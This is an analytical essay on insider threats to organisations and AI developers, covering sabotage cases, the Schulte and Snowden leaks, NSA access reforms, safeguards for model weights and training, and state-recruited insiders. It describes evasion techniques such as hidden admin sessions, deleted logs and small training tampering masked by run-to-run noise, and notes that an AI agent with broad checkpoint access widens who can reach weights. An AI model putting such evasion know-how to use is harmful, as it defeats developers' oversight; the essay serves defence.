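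The model's most useful idea for employers is that sanctions can backfire, but the evidence for it is ambiguous. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak write that organisations often ignored worrying behaviour. But in the 2005 study, that behaviour had consequences for the insider in 74% of the cases where it appeared, so many employers did respond. When an attack follows a reprimand, the reprimand may have provoked it, but it is equally possible that the angriest employees collect the most reprimands and would have attacked anyway. A collection of sabotage cases also leaves out employees whom a reprimand calmed down.

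Employers have to discipline people, but they can review a person's access on the day they demote or suspend them, which makes sense whichever explanation is right. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak also recommend clear job descriptions, regular reviews, rules that apply to everyone and counselling for staff under strain. They acknowledge that these ideas rest on expert opinion, because the case files rarely held the data needed to test them.

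### The trust trap

MERIT also includes a loop in which managers who trust an employee see less need to check on them and let monitoring lapse. The managers then discover fewer warning signs, which seems to confirm that their trust was justified, even though the real risk may be rising. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak call this the "trust trap" and say it can continue until the damage is obvious to everyone.

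Trusting staff helps morale and productivity, but it is probably riskiest with senior technical people, who often have the widest access and the longest record of good work. The administrator at the defence manufacturer had built the network himself, so few people there could have checked what he was doing to it.

Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak suggest logging online activity across the whole network and then looking more closely at people who worry their managers. Only the general logging covers trusted employees, because their managers have no worries about them. It also helps to make checks routine, for example by auditing all accounts every three months, so that no one is singled out. If an audit starts with one engineer's account, that engineer may conclude that the company suspects them.

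Too much monitoring causes problems of its own. *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence*, an article by researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which includes CERT, describes a survey of people who run insider risk programmes. Many worried that relying heavily on controls would damage trust, infringe employees' rights, slow work and drive away good staff.

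### Whether fairer treatment reduces harm

If grievances lead to sabotage, handling them better should prevent some of it. Nobody has tested this directly on saboteurs. The nearest thing to an experiment concerns the theft of tools and supplies from factories.

Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, studied an American manufacturer that had lost two large contracts. Instead of laying people off, it cut everyone's pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. Greenberg chose at random which plant would get a proper explanation:

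- At Plant A, the company president met the staff for about 90 minutes, said how much he regretted the cut, showed charts of the company's finances and explained that the cut applied to everyone, himself included. He spent about an hour answering questions.
- At Plant B, a vice president spoke for about 15 minutes. He blamed the lost contracts, offered no apology and took one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane.
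- Plant C, which the lost contracts did not affect, kept its normal pay and served as a comparison.

Staff from headquarters, who did not know what Greenberg expected to find, measured unexplained inventory losses each week for 30 weeks. During the ten-week pay cut, losses averaged 8.9% at Plant B, where the company explained the cut badly, 5.7% at Plant A, where it explained the cut well, and 3.7% at Plant C. The plants did not differ significantly before or after the cut. Theft exceeded Plant C's level by 5.2 percentage points at Plant B and 2 points at Plant A, so the good explanation was associated with about 60% less extra theft. Plant B also had 12 of the 13 resignations during the cut.

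This is encouraging, especially since the better explanation took the company little more than an afternoon. But each treatment went to a single plant, and assigning two plants by coin toss cannot even out the differences between them. Perhaps the workers at Plant B already had a more relaxed attitude to stealing and needed only an excuse. The good explanation also combined a more senior speaker with more information, sympathy and time, and Greenberg could not tell which mattered. He also did not know which workers stole, or whether they wanted the goods or to hurt the company.

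*Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey of workers at 18 fast-food restaurants, found that workers' views on whether their employer followed fair procedures helped explain how much theft they saw around them. Their views on whether they got a fair share and how considerately managers treated them did not. If the same holds elsewhere, an employer that cannot give people what they want can still benefit from making decisions in a way they consider fair. However, the survey cannot rule out that seeing a lot of theft also makes workers think less of their managers.

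Neither study is about people who attack computer systems. SEI researchers have tried to fill this gap by studying perceived organisational support, which is how far employees believe that their employer values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) first rated three insider cases on perceived support, engagement with the job and connection with colleagues. Support was negative in all three cases, engagement in two and connection in one, so they focused on support when they surveyed organisations with insider threat programmes.

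The survey produced 23 usable responses, one per organisation. Each respondent knew about the organisation's insider cases and estimated how supported its employees felt and how often they used computers to commit theft or sabotage. One extra point on the five-point support scale was associated with about one point less on the misbehaviour scale (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 2.71). The association with fair treatment, considered separately, was weaker, at about a third of a point.

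The interval excludes zero, but the data are limited. Only 22% of the respondents answered every question, so the researchers estimated the missing answers. Each respondent also supplied both of the measures being compared, so someone who has just spent a bad year investigating colleagues may well rate the employer poorly on everything. Moore, Perl and colleagues warn that their sample, recruited through a professional network, does not allow conclusions about organisations in general.

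The researchers also simulated an organisation of about 1,000 people. When they halved the rate at which employees became dissatisfied and raised the rate of recovery by half, the number of insider incidents over 20 years fell from about six to three. This adds no evidence that supportive management works, because they had assumed that a fixed 0.2% of disgruntled employees would attack each year, so fewer disgruntled employees had to mean fewer attacks.

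*Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence* nevertheless recommends that employers adopt supportive practices now. That seems reasonable, mainly because honest feedback, fair promotion decisions and help for people under stress are worth having even if they never prevent sabotage. It would be less reasonable for a company to rely on these practices instead of closing old accounts.

### Internal reporting channels

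Employers can only handle grievances they hear about, so they need reporting channels. These channels can also alert them to sabotage, since in almost a third of the sabotage incidents someone else knew what the insider was up to. A colleague who has noticed something odd may not want to raise it with a manager, particularly if the manager is part of the problem.

The largest study of such channels is *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020). It uses data from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting systems for employers, on nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. Of these reports, 54.9% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 15.7% concerned business integrity, including bribery and conflicts of interest, and 11.8% concerned misuse of company assets.

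Stubben and Welch found that firms with more internal reports later faced fewer and smaller fines and major lawsuits. Their 2018 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, gives figures for an earlier version of the study. An increase of one standard deviation in use of the reporting system, a fairly large difference between firms, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements. Heavier use was not associated with more reports to regulators.

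Reports may reduce lawsuits because managers learn about problems while they are still small. But well-run companies may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons. The companies that used reporting systems most tended to be more profitable and were less likely to have weak corporate governance. Stubben and Welch control for related differences but cannot rule out all of them. The study also does not measure sabotage or theft by insiders, which are different kinds of harm from lawsuits.

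### The ByteDance intern

In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accused an intern of sabotaging the training of an AI model. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleges that the intern, a doctoral student named Tian, tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how ByteDance allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August.

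The story became public in October in a more dramatic form. Fortune (2024) described Chinese social media posts claiming that a trainee had injected code into a cluster of graphics processors, altered parameters and caused up to $10 million in damage. Some posts claimed he sat in meetings about the problem "pretending to be clueless". According to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*, ByteDance denied the rumoured scale of the losses and said the tampering had affected one research project and none of its official ones. It then sued Tian for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. Companies in China often sue employees, but a claim of this size against an intern is unusual, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024).

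If ByteDance's account is right, the case starts much as MERIT would predict, with a technically skilled person who expected something and did not get it. Unlike in most of the 49 incidents, the intern still worked at the company, so promptly closing former employees' accounts would not have helped. AI developers regularly create the kind of grievance alleged here, because researchers usually want more computing power than the company has and some requests have to be refused. Greenberg's results suggest that it is worth explaining those decisions properly, and the restaurant survey suggests that it is worth having a fair procedure for making them.

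Sabotage of model training can also look like an ordinary failure. Most victims in the 2005 study found out when a system failed or data looked wrong. But training runs fail for innocent reasons too, and a model can turn out worse than expected because of a bug, poor settings or an idea that didn't work. A saboteur who makes small changes could waste weeks of other people's time before anyone suspects a crime.

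Keeney and colleagues recommended two-person control over critical changes, and integrity checks that reveal changes afterwards. For model training, this points to several measures:

- A second person approves each change to shared training code before it runs, and the system records who made the change and who approved it.
- The system logs the exact code, data and settings that each run uses, so that staff can compare what ran with what somebody approved.
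- Whenever the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights partway through training, it also computes a cryptographic hash. This is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The system stores the hash where the people running the training cannot edit it, and checks it again before anyone loads the file.
- Staff load checkpoints only in formats that contain nothing but data. Some common formats can carry code that runs when someone opens the file, so a person who swaps one checkpoint for another could take over the machine that loads it.
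- From time to time, someone repeats a short stretch of training from an older checkpoint, on separate machines, and compares the results.

The hash shows that nobody has changed a checkpoint since the system saved it, but it will still match if someone tampered with the training beforehand. Repeating part of the training could catch this, but the computing time is expensive. Large training runs also rarely give exactly the same numbers twice, so staff must allow for small differences, and a careful saboteur might hide changes within them. Requiring a second person's approval can catch tampering earlier, provided that person actually reads the code.

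Protecting model weights against sabotage can also make them easier to steal. Backups help a company recover if someone destroys or corrupts the originals, but each backup is another copy that a thief could take. A developer therefore needs to guard its backups as strictly as the working copy and ensure that no single administrator can access both.

### Saboteurs, whistleblowers and believers in open weights

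So far the grievances have mostly been personal, about pay, status or resources. An employee may also believe that the employer is wronging other people. AI developers should expect this kind of complaint, because they pay some of their staff to look for dangers in the company's products. A security team that treats every unhappy employee as a potential saboteur will handle such complaints badly.

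A saboteur wants to cause damage and needs the ability to change or delete things. Fair treatment may help early on, but once someone has started to prepare an attack, the employer has to rely on limited access, working backups and colleagues who speak up.

A whistleblower wants somebody with authority to act on a particular wrong. That takes evidence, such as a test result, an email or an internal report, and almost never the weights themselves. A developer can therefore restrict access to its weights very tightly without hindering whistleblowers. Algorithmic secrets are harder to restrict without doing so, because the document that shows a safety problem may also describe an unpublished training method. If the company forbids staff to share any such document with anyone, it hides the safety problem along with the method. It needs to name people who may receive the evidence, including at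 least one who does not report to the managers concerned.

An employee may like his colleagues and feel well paid, but think model weights should be public because no company should keep such a powerful technology to itself. A hotline cannot resolve his objection to the secrecy itself. The company can listen, explain its reasons and offer him work without access to the weights. But if he remains unpersuaded, he needs to publish the weights only once, because nobody can recall a published copy. Limits on copying therefore matter much more in his case than grievance procedures. The 49 incidents offer little guidance on such employees, because Keeney and colleagues selected cases in which the insider mainly wanted to do harm.

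People do not always fit one description. Joshua Schulte, who gave the CIA's hacking tools to WikiLeaks, had been in a bitter workplace dispute, so a leak that looks political from outside can have a personal grievance behind it. Managers can just as easily make the opposite mistake of dismissing a serious warning because the person who gives it is also angry about a missed promotion, and that mistake is more convenient for the employer.

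### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

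The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

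Both accounts could be partly right. An employee whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator can still share information the company had not cleared, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more readily against people who annoy it. The public statements do not establish whether either happened.

The effect on other employees does not depend on the answer. They see that three people who worked on safety, at least one of whom dealt with an outside evaluator, have lost their jobs over the handling of information. They cannot see the evidence, and OpenAI may be unable to show it to them without revealing the material it wanted to protect. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had also fired two researchers for alleged leaking in 2024. One of them worked on a safety team and the other had spent time on one,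 and it was unclear what information they had leaked. An employee who doesn't know exactly what they are allowed to share may err on the side of caution and keep quiet about a real problem.

The researchers' fear does not show how large the risk is, and they have an interest in how people see the dismissals. Still, the risk is serious enough for a developer to plan for. The developer can write down in advance what staff may tell outside evaluators and whom to ask when they are unsure, and can have someone outside the management chain review any proposed dismissal of an employee who has raised safety concerns. *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence* suggests that investigators should look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt, and that employers should pair sanctions with a confidential grievance procedure.

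A developer can also track how many internal reports it receives. Across the companies that Stubben and Welch studied, those with fewer internal reports tended to have more legal trouble later, so managers could be wrong to take a drop in reports after a dismissal as a sign that the troublemakers have gone.

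## Access that grows beyond the job

Many of the saboteurs in CERT's cases got in through access that their employers should already have removed. Access creep is the build-up of access rights beyond what a person's present job needs. Suppose an engineer joins the team that trains models and gets permission to read its storage. A year later she moves to a product team, where she gets new permissions and keeps the old ones. After three such moves she can read the files of four teams. Rights tend to pile up because people complain at once when they can't open a file they need but rarely report having too much access.

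Access creep is easy to confuse with four other problems that also give people access they shouldn't have, but the causes and remedies differ.

| Problem | How it arises | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Access creep | People change jobs or finish projects and keep their old rights | Periodic reviews; rights that expire; a fresh set of rights at each transfer |
| Access too broad from the start | The employer gives everyone in a role the same wide rights, because that is easier than working out who needs what | Least privilege |
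| Accounts left open after departure | Nobody tells the IT staff that a person has left, or they hear too late | Personnel records that trigger the closing of accounts |
| Shared passwords | A team uses one login because it is convenient | A separate login for each person; a new password whenever someone leaves |
| Access paths nobody recorded | A manager grants access informally and forgets, or an insider creates a secret account | A written record of who can reach what; regular searches for accounts missing from it |

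Least privilege means giving each person only the access their current task requires, and only until the task is done. It takes a lot of work because somebody has to find out what access each task requires and keep that record up to date.

Periodic reviews are easier to start but easy to do badly. A manager goes through a list of the team's permissions and confirms the ones people still need. If the manager doesn't know what half the entries are for, and refusing one might stop somebody's work, it's simplest to approve the whole list. Expiring rights end on a set date unless the holder asks for them again, so forgotten permissions disappear without anyone noticing them. But a right can also expire in the middle of an urgent job, and if renewal takes one click, people will probably renew everything.

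CERT's figures are better evidence of access that was broad from the start than of access that grew over time. Moore and colleagues, who built the MERIT model of how sabotage develops, report that 90% of the saboteurs in the 49 incidents received administrator rights or other privileged access when they joined. Reviewers checking whether these people still needed their access would often have concluded that they did.

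The same researchers sort an insider's paths into a system by whether the employer knows about them. A known path becomes unknown when people forget it, and an audit can make it known again. Insiders also add unknown paths by setting up secret accounts or stealing passwords, as 75% of those in the 30 modelled cases did. An employer can close only the paths it knows about, and Moore and colleagues advise closing all of those before telling someone they are being dismissed.

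Even a conscientious employer can miss an account when revoking a departing employee's access. According to a court document published by the Justice Department, the magazine Comstock's revoked an employee's access when he resigned, but the person who did this didn't know about the Google account behind the magazine's YouTube channel. Someone later deleted the channel, and the magazine came to suspect the former employee. Rebuilding the channel took almost 60 hours, and the magazine never got the channel's nearly 700 subscribers back.

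### Joshua Schulte and the CIA's hacking tools

Joshua Schulte worked from 2012 to 2016 as a software developer at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which built tools for breaking into foreign computers. For a time he also administered one of the servers the developers used. The Justice Department press release *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Shulte Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison* describes how he lost his administrator rights and got them back.

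In March 2016, after disputes between Schulte and another developer, the CIA moved him to a different branch, which took him off one of his projects. In April he used his administrator powers to give himself control of that project again. Somebody noticed, and the center's leaders ordered that administrator rights pass from the developers to another division. Schulte received a warning about restoring rights the agency had taken away.

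But before he lost the rights, he had secretly opened an administrator session on one of the servers, and it was still running. On 20 April, after his colleagues had left the office, he used it to restore his privileges, break into the backups and copy the archives of the center's tools. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. From home he sent the material to WikiLeaks, which began publishing it as Vault 7 on 7 March 2017.

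Through access creep, Schulte kept his powers over the server that held his old project after he transferred. The CIA responded within weeks, but the response failed because nobody had ended his open session. On many systems, removing a person's rights takes effect only at the next login, so open sessions keep their access. To revoke access properly, staff have to end every open session and replace any keys or passwords the person knows, preferably before anyone warns them.

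Preventing administrators from changing their own permissions would also have helped. A rule requiring a second person to approve such changes would have blocked the first act, and the second too if the software enforced it. Logs need similar protection. If the system copies each entry to a machine that the system's administrators can't edit, deleting the originals hides very little.

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) describes the conditions that made this possible. The center did not monitor what users did on its development network and had no effective controls on removable media. Users shared administrator-level passwords. Most of the sensitive tools were not kept in separate compartments, and users could access old data indefinitely. The task force called everyday security "woefully lax", yet the network complied with every CIA requirement in force at the time. The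 agency's reviews of privileged users covered its main office network but left out people with similar powers on specialised systems like this one.

The task force could only estimate that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data, because nobody had recorded users' activity. The CIA learned of the theft a year after it happened, when WikiLeaks announced it. The task force wrote that if the thief had quietly given the files to a foreign government instead, the agency might still not have known.

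The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the Gold folder, which held the final versions of the tools. Gold was better protected, and at several terabytes it was harder to export. WikiLeaks had also published older material even though Gold held newer versions that were easier to use. This is mildly encouraging for AI developers, whose weights are of a similar size. But the task force couldn't rule out a loss of 34 terabytes overall, so size alone is not much reassurance.

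Shared access also made it harder to say who was responsible. According to ITPro's *CIA Vault 7 leak blamed on "woefully lax" attitude to cyber security*, Schulte's lawyers argued that security was so weak that hundreds of other people working for the agency could have reached the same files. A jury convicted him of contempt of court and lying to the FBI in March 2020, but he was not convicted of the theft until a second trial in July 2022. His 40-year sentence also covers unrelated child pornography offences.

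### Edward Snowden and what an administrator can reach

Edward Snowden was a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from NSA systems in Hawaii between August 2012 and May 2013. Newspapers began publishing some of them in June 2013. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016) called this the most damaging public release of classified information in US intelligence history. Many of Snowden's supporters regard him as a whistleblower, but whether he was one doesn't change how his access worked.

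System administrators have broad access from their first day because the job, as most organisations design it, requires it. Running backups takes software that can copy every file, including files on subjects the administrator has no reason to read. An administrator who repairs permissions can usually change their own, and can often alter the setting that would keep an ordinary analyst out of a folder. Jack Teixeira, the Air National Guardsman who posted classified documents online, worked in IT support.

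Snowden had to get the documents out as well as read them. In *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*, Schneier quotes the journalist Marcy Wheeler, who distinguishes two kinds of access Snowden had. One was the privileged access of people who maintain and operate the NSA's systems. The other was permission to move data on and off those systems with removable media such as thumb drives. The NSA called people with this permission data transfer agents, and one person could hold both roles. If the NSA had separated the roles, a thief would have had to recruit or deceive someone else.

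The security company Sophos says Snowden used his role as an administrator to persuade colleagues to give him their login details. Snowden has denied tricking colleagues. If Sophos is right, reducing his own access rights would have only partly limited what he could reach, because he could still have used theirs.

An organisation can also let administrators run a system without letting them read what is on it. If it encrypts the files and gives the keys to a different team, administrators can still back up, move and restore the files but see only scrambled data. This works less well for files the system has to use constantly, because the machine must then hold a key, which its administrators may be able to obtain.

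### What the NSA fixed after Snowden

In June 2013 the NSA began a programme of 40 reforms called Secure the Net. The agency's director wanted all of them finished by June 2015, but that month the agency told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34. Congress then asked for an independent check. *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), the resulting audit by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, covered seven reforms that the auditors considered especially important. Between January and July 2016 they visited four sites, in or near Washington and in Texas, Utah and North Carolina.

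| Promised reform | State in 2016 | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| A new model of system administration | In place | Tiers of access matched to people's tasks |
| A count of system administrators | In place | The NSA had sorted administrators into tiers and removed privileged access from some users who didn't need it |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly in place | Unlocked server racks at three of the four sites; no guidance on managing keys |
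| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly in place | Some high-risk administrators still outside the scheme |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective | The number rose |
| Fewer data transfer agents | Not effective | The number rose |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective | Monitoring did not cover all of them |

The second and fifth rows can both be true. The NSA did take privileged access away from people who didn't need it, and FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), a news report on the audit, said the agency had "culled" its system administrators. But the NSA kept approving new requests, and the total grew.

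The NSA did not know at the start how many privileged users it had. The number it gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence came from a manually kept spreadsheet, which the agency no longer had by the time the auditors asked. Between July and September 2013, the agency removed one group's access and made those users reapply with a justification, while the rest kept theirs. This gave the NSA its first usable count, but it reported that count as a reduction instead of using it as a baseline. The number of privileged users then rose steadily until May 2016.

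The NSA handled its data transfer agents similarly. Its list of agents had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's disclosures. In January 2014 the agency required everyone who wanted the permission to apply for it. It received fewer applications than its unsupported estimate of the old total and declared the reform complete. Over the next 12 months, the number of approved agents rose.

The increase in privileged users might have been justified. The NSA told the auditors that its work changed daily with world events, and a growing network may well need more people to run it. But the agency had no agreed figure for how many privileged users its work required, so neither it nor the auditors could tell whether the added users were needed. The numbers are also redacted in the declassified audit, so readers can't tell whether the increase was large.

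The NSA defended its approach as a quick, tactical response to an emergency. It objected that no set of reforms could eliminate insider risk, and said it was proud of what it had achieved while keeping operations running. The auditors accepted the urgency and agreed that the reforms had reduced some risk. But they concluded that the agency had called some reforms complete when they were only partly done, mainly because it had no plan for measuring completion.

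In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee was still concerned that the NSA and the other intelligence agencies had not done enough to prevent another massive leak. Six years after Snowden's leaks, Defense One (2019) reported that an inspector general had again found NSA data centres and equipment rooms without proper two-person access controls. The NSA had these gaps despite having money, a direct order from its director and a very public reason to act. An AI developer that announces two-person control should expect enforcing it at every door to be much harder than announcing it.

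The audit has limits as evidence. The auditors chose the four sites themselves rather than at random. They tested whether the NSA had put its controls in place, not how many thefts those controls would have stopped.

### Who needs to reach model weights

At an AI developer, four kinds of work involve the weights, but few of the people doing it need to read the file:

- Training: the training software reads and changes the weights constantly. Researchers write that software and choose its settings, and most of them can do so without opening a checkpoint themselves. But code that can read the weights can also copy them, so permission to run unreviewed code on the training machines can amount to access to the weights.
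- Inference, or running the finished model to answer queries: servers load the weights into memory. The engineers who maintain the serving software need to measure its speed and fix faults, which they can mostly do with a smaller model.
- Evaluation: testers send the model questions and study its answers. Some tests involve retraining the model or looking at its internal calculations, and a developer can offer tools for both that never hand over the file.
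- Operations: administrators look after the storage, the computing clusters and the backups. Their position is the closest to Snowden's, since a person who can restore a backup can usually copy it.

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose that developers separately count the staff and contractors who can query a model, fine-tune it (train it further for a purpose) and reach its weights. Models with reduced safety filters would have their own figures, and the counts would include access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. Because these details could help a thief, they suggest that developers send them to regulators in confidence.

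The NSA's reforms failed at counting the people with access. A developer needs to generate this list automatically from the systems that grant access, and to do so often enough to see the trend. It also needs a target number based on what the work requires, because fewer people with access means fewer who might misuse it. Using last year's total as the target would build any gradual growth in access into the new standard.

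A list of the people with access will also leave out AI models. Delaney and colleagues note that models working inside a company may have access to its code, training systems and weights. Suppose a developer lets an AI agent restart failed training runs, and gives it read access to every checkpoint so that a missing permission never stops it. Any employee who can instruct the agent may then be able to reach checkpoints that their own account can't open. A proper count of access would have to include the agent's permissions and everyone who can instruct it.

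### How copies multiply

Developers save checkpoints during training so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. Suppose a 90-day run saves one each day. If the developer keeps every tenth checkpoint and stores each in three places, it has 27 copies to protect. The late checkpoints may be nearly as good as the finished model, so a thief who can't reach the final version may settle for the one from ten days earlier.

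Developers also make variants of a finished model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of AI companies, lists several kinds that stay mostly or entirely inside the company. Developers use helpful-only models, which lack the usual safeguards, for testing. Researchers train model organisms to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. Others help run the company's own research, or answer questions on subjects such as cybersecurity more freely than the public version does. A small research team may keep a variant like this for a single experiment and never put it through the checks that a public release would get.

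Losing some of these variants would be worse than losing the product, because a thief would not have to remove the safeguards. The CIA guarded its Gold folder well but kept older tools where anyone on the network could open them. A developer that strictly protects the release version but leaves research copies in ordinary team storage would be doing the same.

Expiry dates work for files as well as permissions. A developer can delete most checkpoints some months after a run ends and move the few it keeps to a store that only a handful of people can open. Researchers will object, with some reason, because old checkpoints let them study how a model learned something and check whether anyone tampered with its training. They can apply to use a stored checkpoint through software that prevents copying, though this takes them some extra time.

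### Contractors and the Mythos Preview incident

Using contractors gives more people access, and the developer doesn't fully control who they are. Another company hires them, may check them less carefully, and finds out before the developer does when one of them leaves.

In April 2026 Anthropic released a model called Mythos Preview only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Delaney and colleagues, the company did not plan a general release because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, and attackers could have used it against major operating systems and browsers. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group of users reportedly reached the model on the day of the limited release, through access that Anthropic had provided to a contractor.

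The essay describes people using the model without taking its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. But the company had restricted the model because of what users might do with it, so unauthorised access was already a failure of that restriction, even with the weights safe on Anthropic's servers.

The incident involved access that reached people it was never meant for, so it was more like a shared password than access creep. A review of Anthropic's own staff would not have found it. A developer can issue each login to a named person at the contractor instead of to the firm, tie it to a particular device, and watch for use from unexpected places. It can also set each login to expire when the person's task ends, so that ending access doesn't depend on the contractor reporting that someone has left.

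### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators need access too. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before releasing them to the public, with little outside scrutiny. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in 2025.

Some models may never reach the public. Delaney and colleagues observe that such models miss the outside testing, audits and public attention that come with a launch, so an evaluator the company lets in may be the only independent person who examines them.

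An evaluator also has less reason than the developer to play down a bad result. A regulator will more readily believe a company's description of its own safeguards if someone from outside has seen the evidence behind it. That person may need more access than an ordinary customer gets, because the evidence may include internal test results and records of how staff use the model.

Evaluators probably pose a greater security risk through what they learn than through any files they could take. They do most of their work through queries, documents and conversations with staff, and if they need to see a model's internal calculations, they can run the necessary tools on the developer's machines. Knowledge is harder to contain than files. An organisation that tests models for several competitors may hear about unpublished methods at each of them. Its staff can still remember those methods after it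 removes them from its published reports, so it makes sense for the organisation to assign separate teams to competing developers, and for each developer to show evaluators a method only when their question depends on it.

The usual remedies for access creep, including named accounts, logged use and an end date, also apply to evaluators. But a developer that dislikes where an investigation is going could avoid scrutiny by letting access lapse and calling it good security practice. The agreement should therefore specify in advance when access ends, and allow the evaluator to say publicly if the developer ends it early.

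## Insiders recruited or planted by a state

Foreign governments gain insiders in three main ways. An employee can volunteer, the government can recruit someone who already works at the target, or it can get its own agent hired there. John Walker volunteered by walking into the Soviet embassy in Washington and later recruited a friend, his brother and his son, so one spy ring can include both volunteers and recruits. Ana Montes was already a Cuban agent when she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. Cuban intelligence had recruited her the year before, and she analysed Cuba for the agency until her arrest in 2001.

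Pre-employment screening has some chance of catching someone like Montes, who had already been recruited when she was hired, but almost no chance of catching someone who is recruited or decides to spy five years later.

### How common each route is

CPNI's 2013 study found that 76% of insider acts were the insider's own idea. Only 6% involved people who had joined the organisation intending to abuse their access. That leaves at most 18% for people someone else recruited after they joined. But CPNI counted every kind of insider act, including fraud and leaks to journalists, so these percentages don't describe state espionage alone.

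PERSEREC's collection covers only espionage. Its 2008 report found that about two-thirds of the Americans who had begun spying since 1990 were volunteers. The rest were recruited, some by friends or relatives. PERSEREC divides spies into volunteers and recruits, so it gives no separate figure for those a state planted.

The 2008 report also describes a change in motives. Money had been the main attraction for many Cold War spies, especially in the 1980s. Spies who began after 1990 were more likely to be naturalised citizens, to have relatives or other ties abroad, and to act out of divided loyalties. About 80% of them received no payment, although some of these were probably caught before they could be paid.

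Both collections probably overstate the share of volunteers. Volunteers have to approach a foreign government without help, often do it clumsily, and sometimes end up talking to an undercover FBI agent. Recruits and planted agents have professionals advising them, so more of them may go unnoticed.

### CERT's 29 thefts for foreign beneficiaries

*Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013), a CERT study, provides the best evidence on companies. It covers 29 cases in which insiders used information technology to steal intellectual property from American organisations for a foreign beneficiary. Some beneficiaries had government backing, but many were ordinary competitors or the thieves' own start-ups.

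In 11 cases, the insider approached the foreign organisation, hoping for a job or some other gain. In six, the foreign organisation made the first approach and provided money or technical help. In the other 12, CERT could not tell which side had made contact first. Volunteers could therefore account for 38% to 79% of the cases, and recruits for 21% to 62%. CERT had no category for insiders who had been planted from the start.

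More than 70% of these thieves were scientists or engineers, against 21% of those who stole for domestic companies. Twenty-six of the 29 planned the theft beforehand, and 27 tried to hide it. On average, thefts for foreign organisations cost the victim four times as much as thefts for domestic ones, partly because American courts have little power to make a company abroad return what it received. But a few enormous losses may account for much of that difference. One victim lost a formula that had cost more than half a billion dollars to develop.

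None of the thieves whose methods are known used malicious code or exploited a technical flaw. Of the 21 insiders whose access rights CERT knew, eleven had permission to see what they stole, six had accounts but no permission for the stolen material, and four had no authorised computer access. Those four bribed colleagues, stole their passwords or tricked them.

Recruitment can be gradual, as it was for a senior research engineer at a manufacturer who was invited to lecture in his country of birth. During the trip, a company there offered him consulting work. Over more than five years, it paid him over $150,000 for his employer's trade secrets, sending the money to his relatives. The employer found out only when it interviewed someone who had worked for the other company. The engineer received probation and home detention for selling secrets worth more than $45 million.

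In 22 of the 29 cases, the insider wanted to benefit an organisation or government in their country of birth, though CERT's more detailed breakdown accounts for 21. All 29 cases involved people who had already stolen something for a foreign beneficiary, so the figure does not measure how likely an employee born abroad is to steal. That likelihood must be very small, given that millions of foreign-born scientists and engineers work in the United States.

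### Saudi recruitment at Twitter

According to US prosecutors, Saudi officials recruited two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015 to collect information about their government's critics. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who helped keep the site running.

Prosecutors said that an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince, gave Abouammo a luxury watch in London in December 2014. Payments of about $300,000 followed, some of them through a relative's bank account in Lebanon. Alzabarah met the same aide in Washington in May 2015 and over the next six months allegedly looked up the private data of more than 6,000 accounts, including those of Saudi dissidents. Such data can include an anonymous poster's phone number and internet address.

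In December 2015 Twitter confronted Alzabarah and sent him home. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and has never stood trial. In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered foreign agent and of other offences, but acquitted him on several counts.

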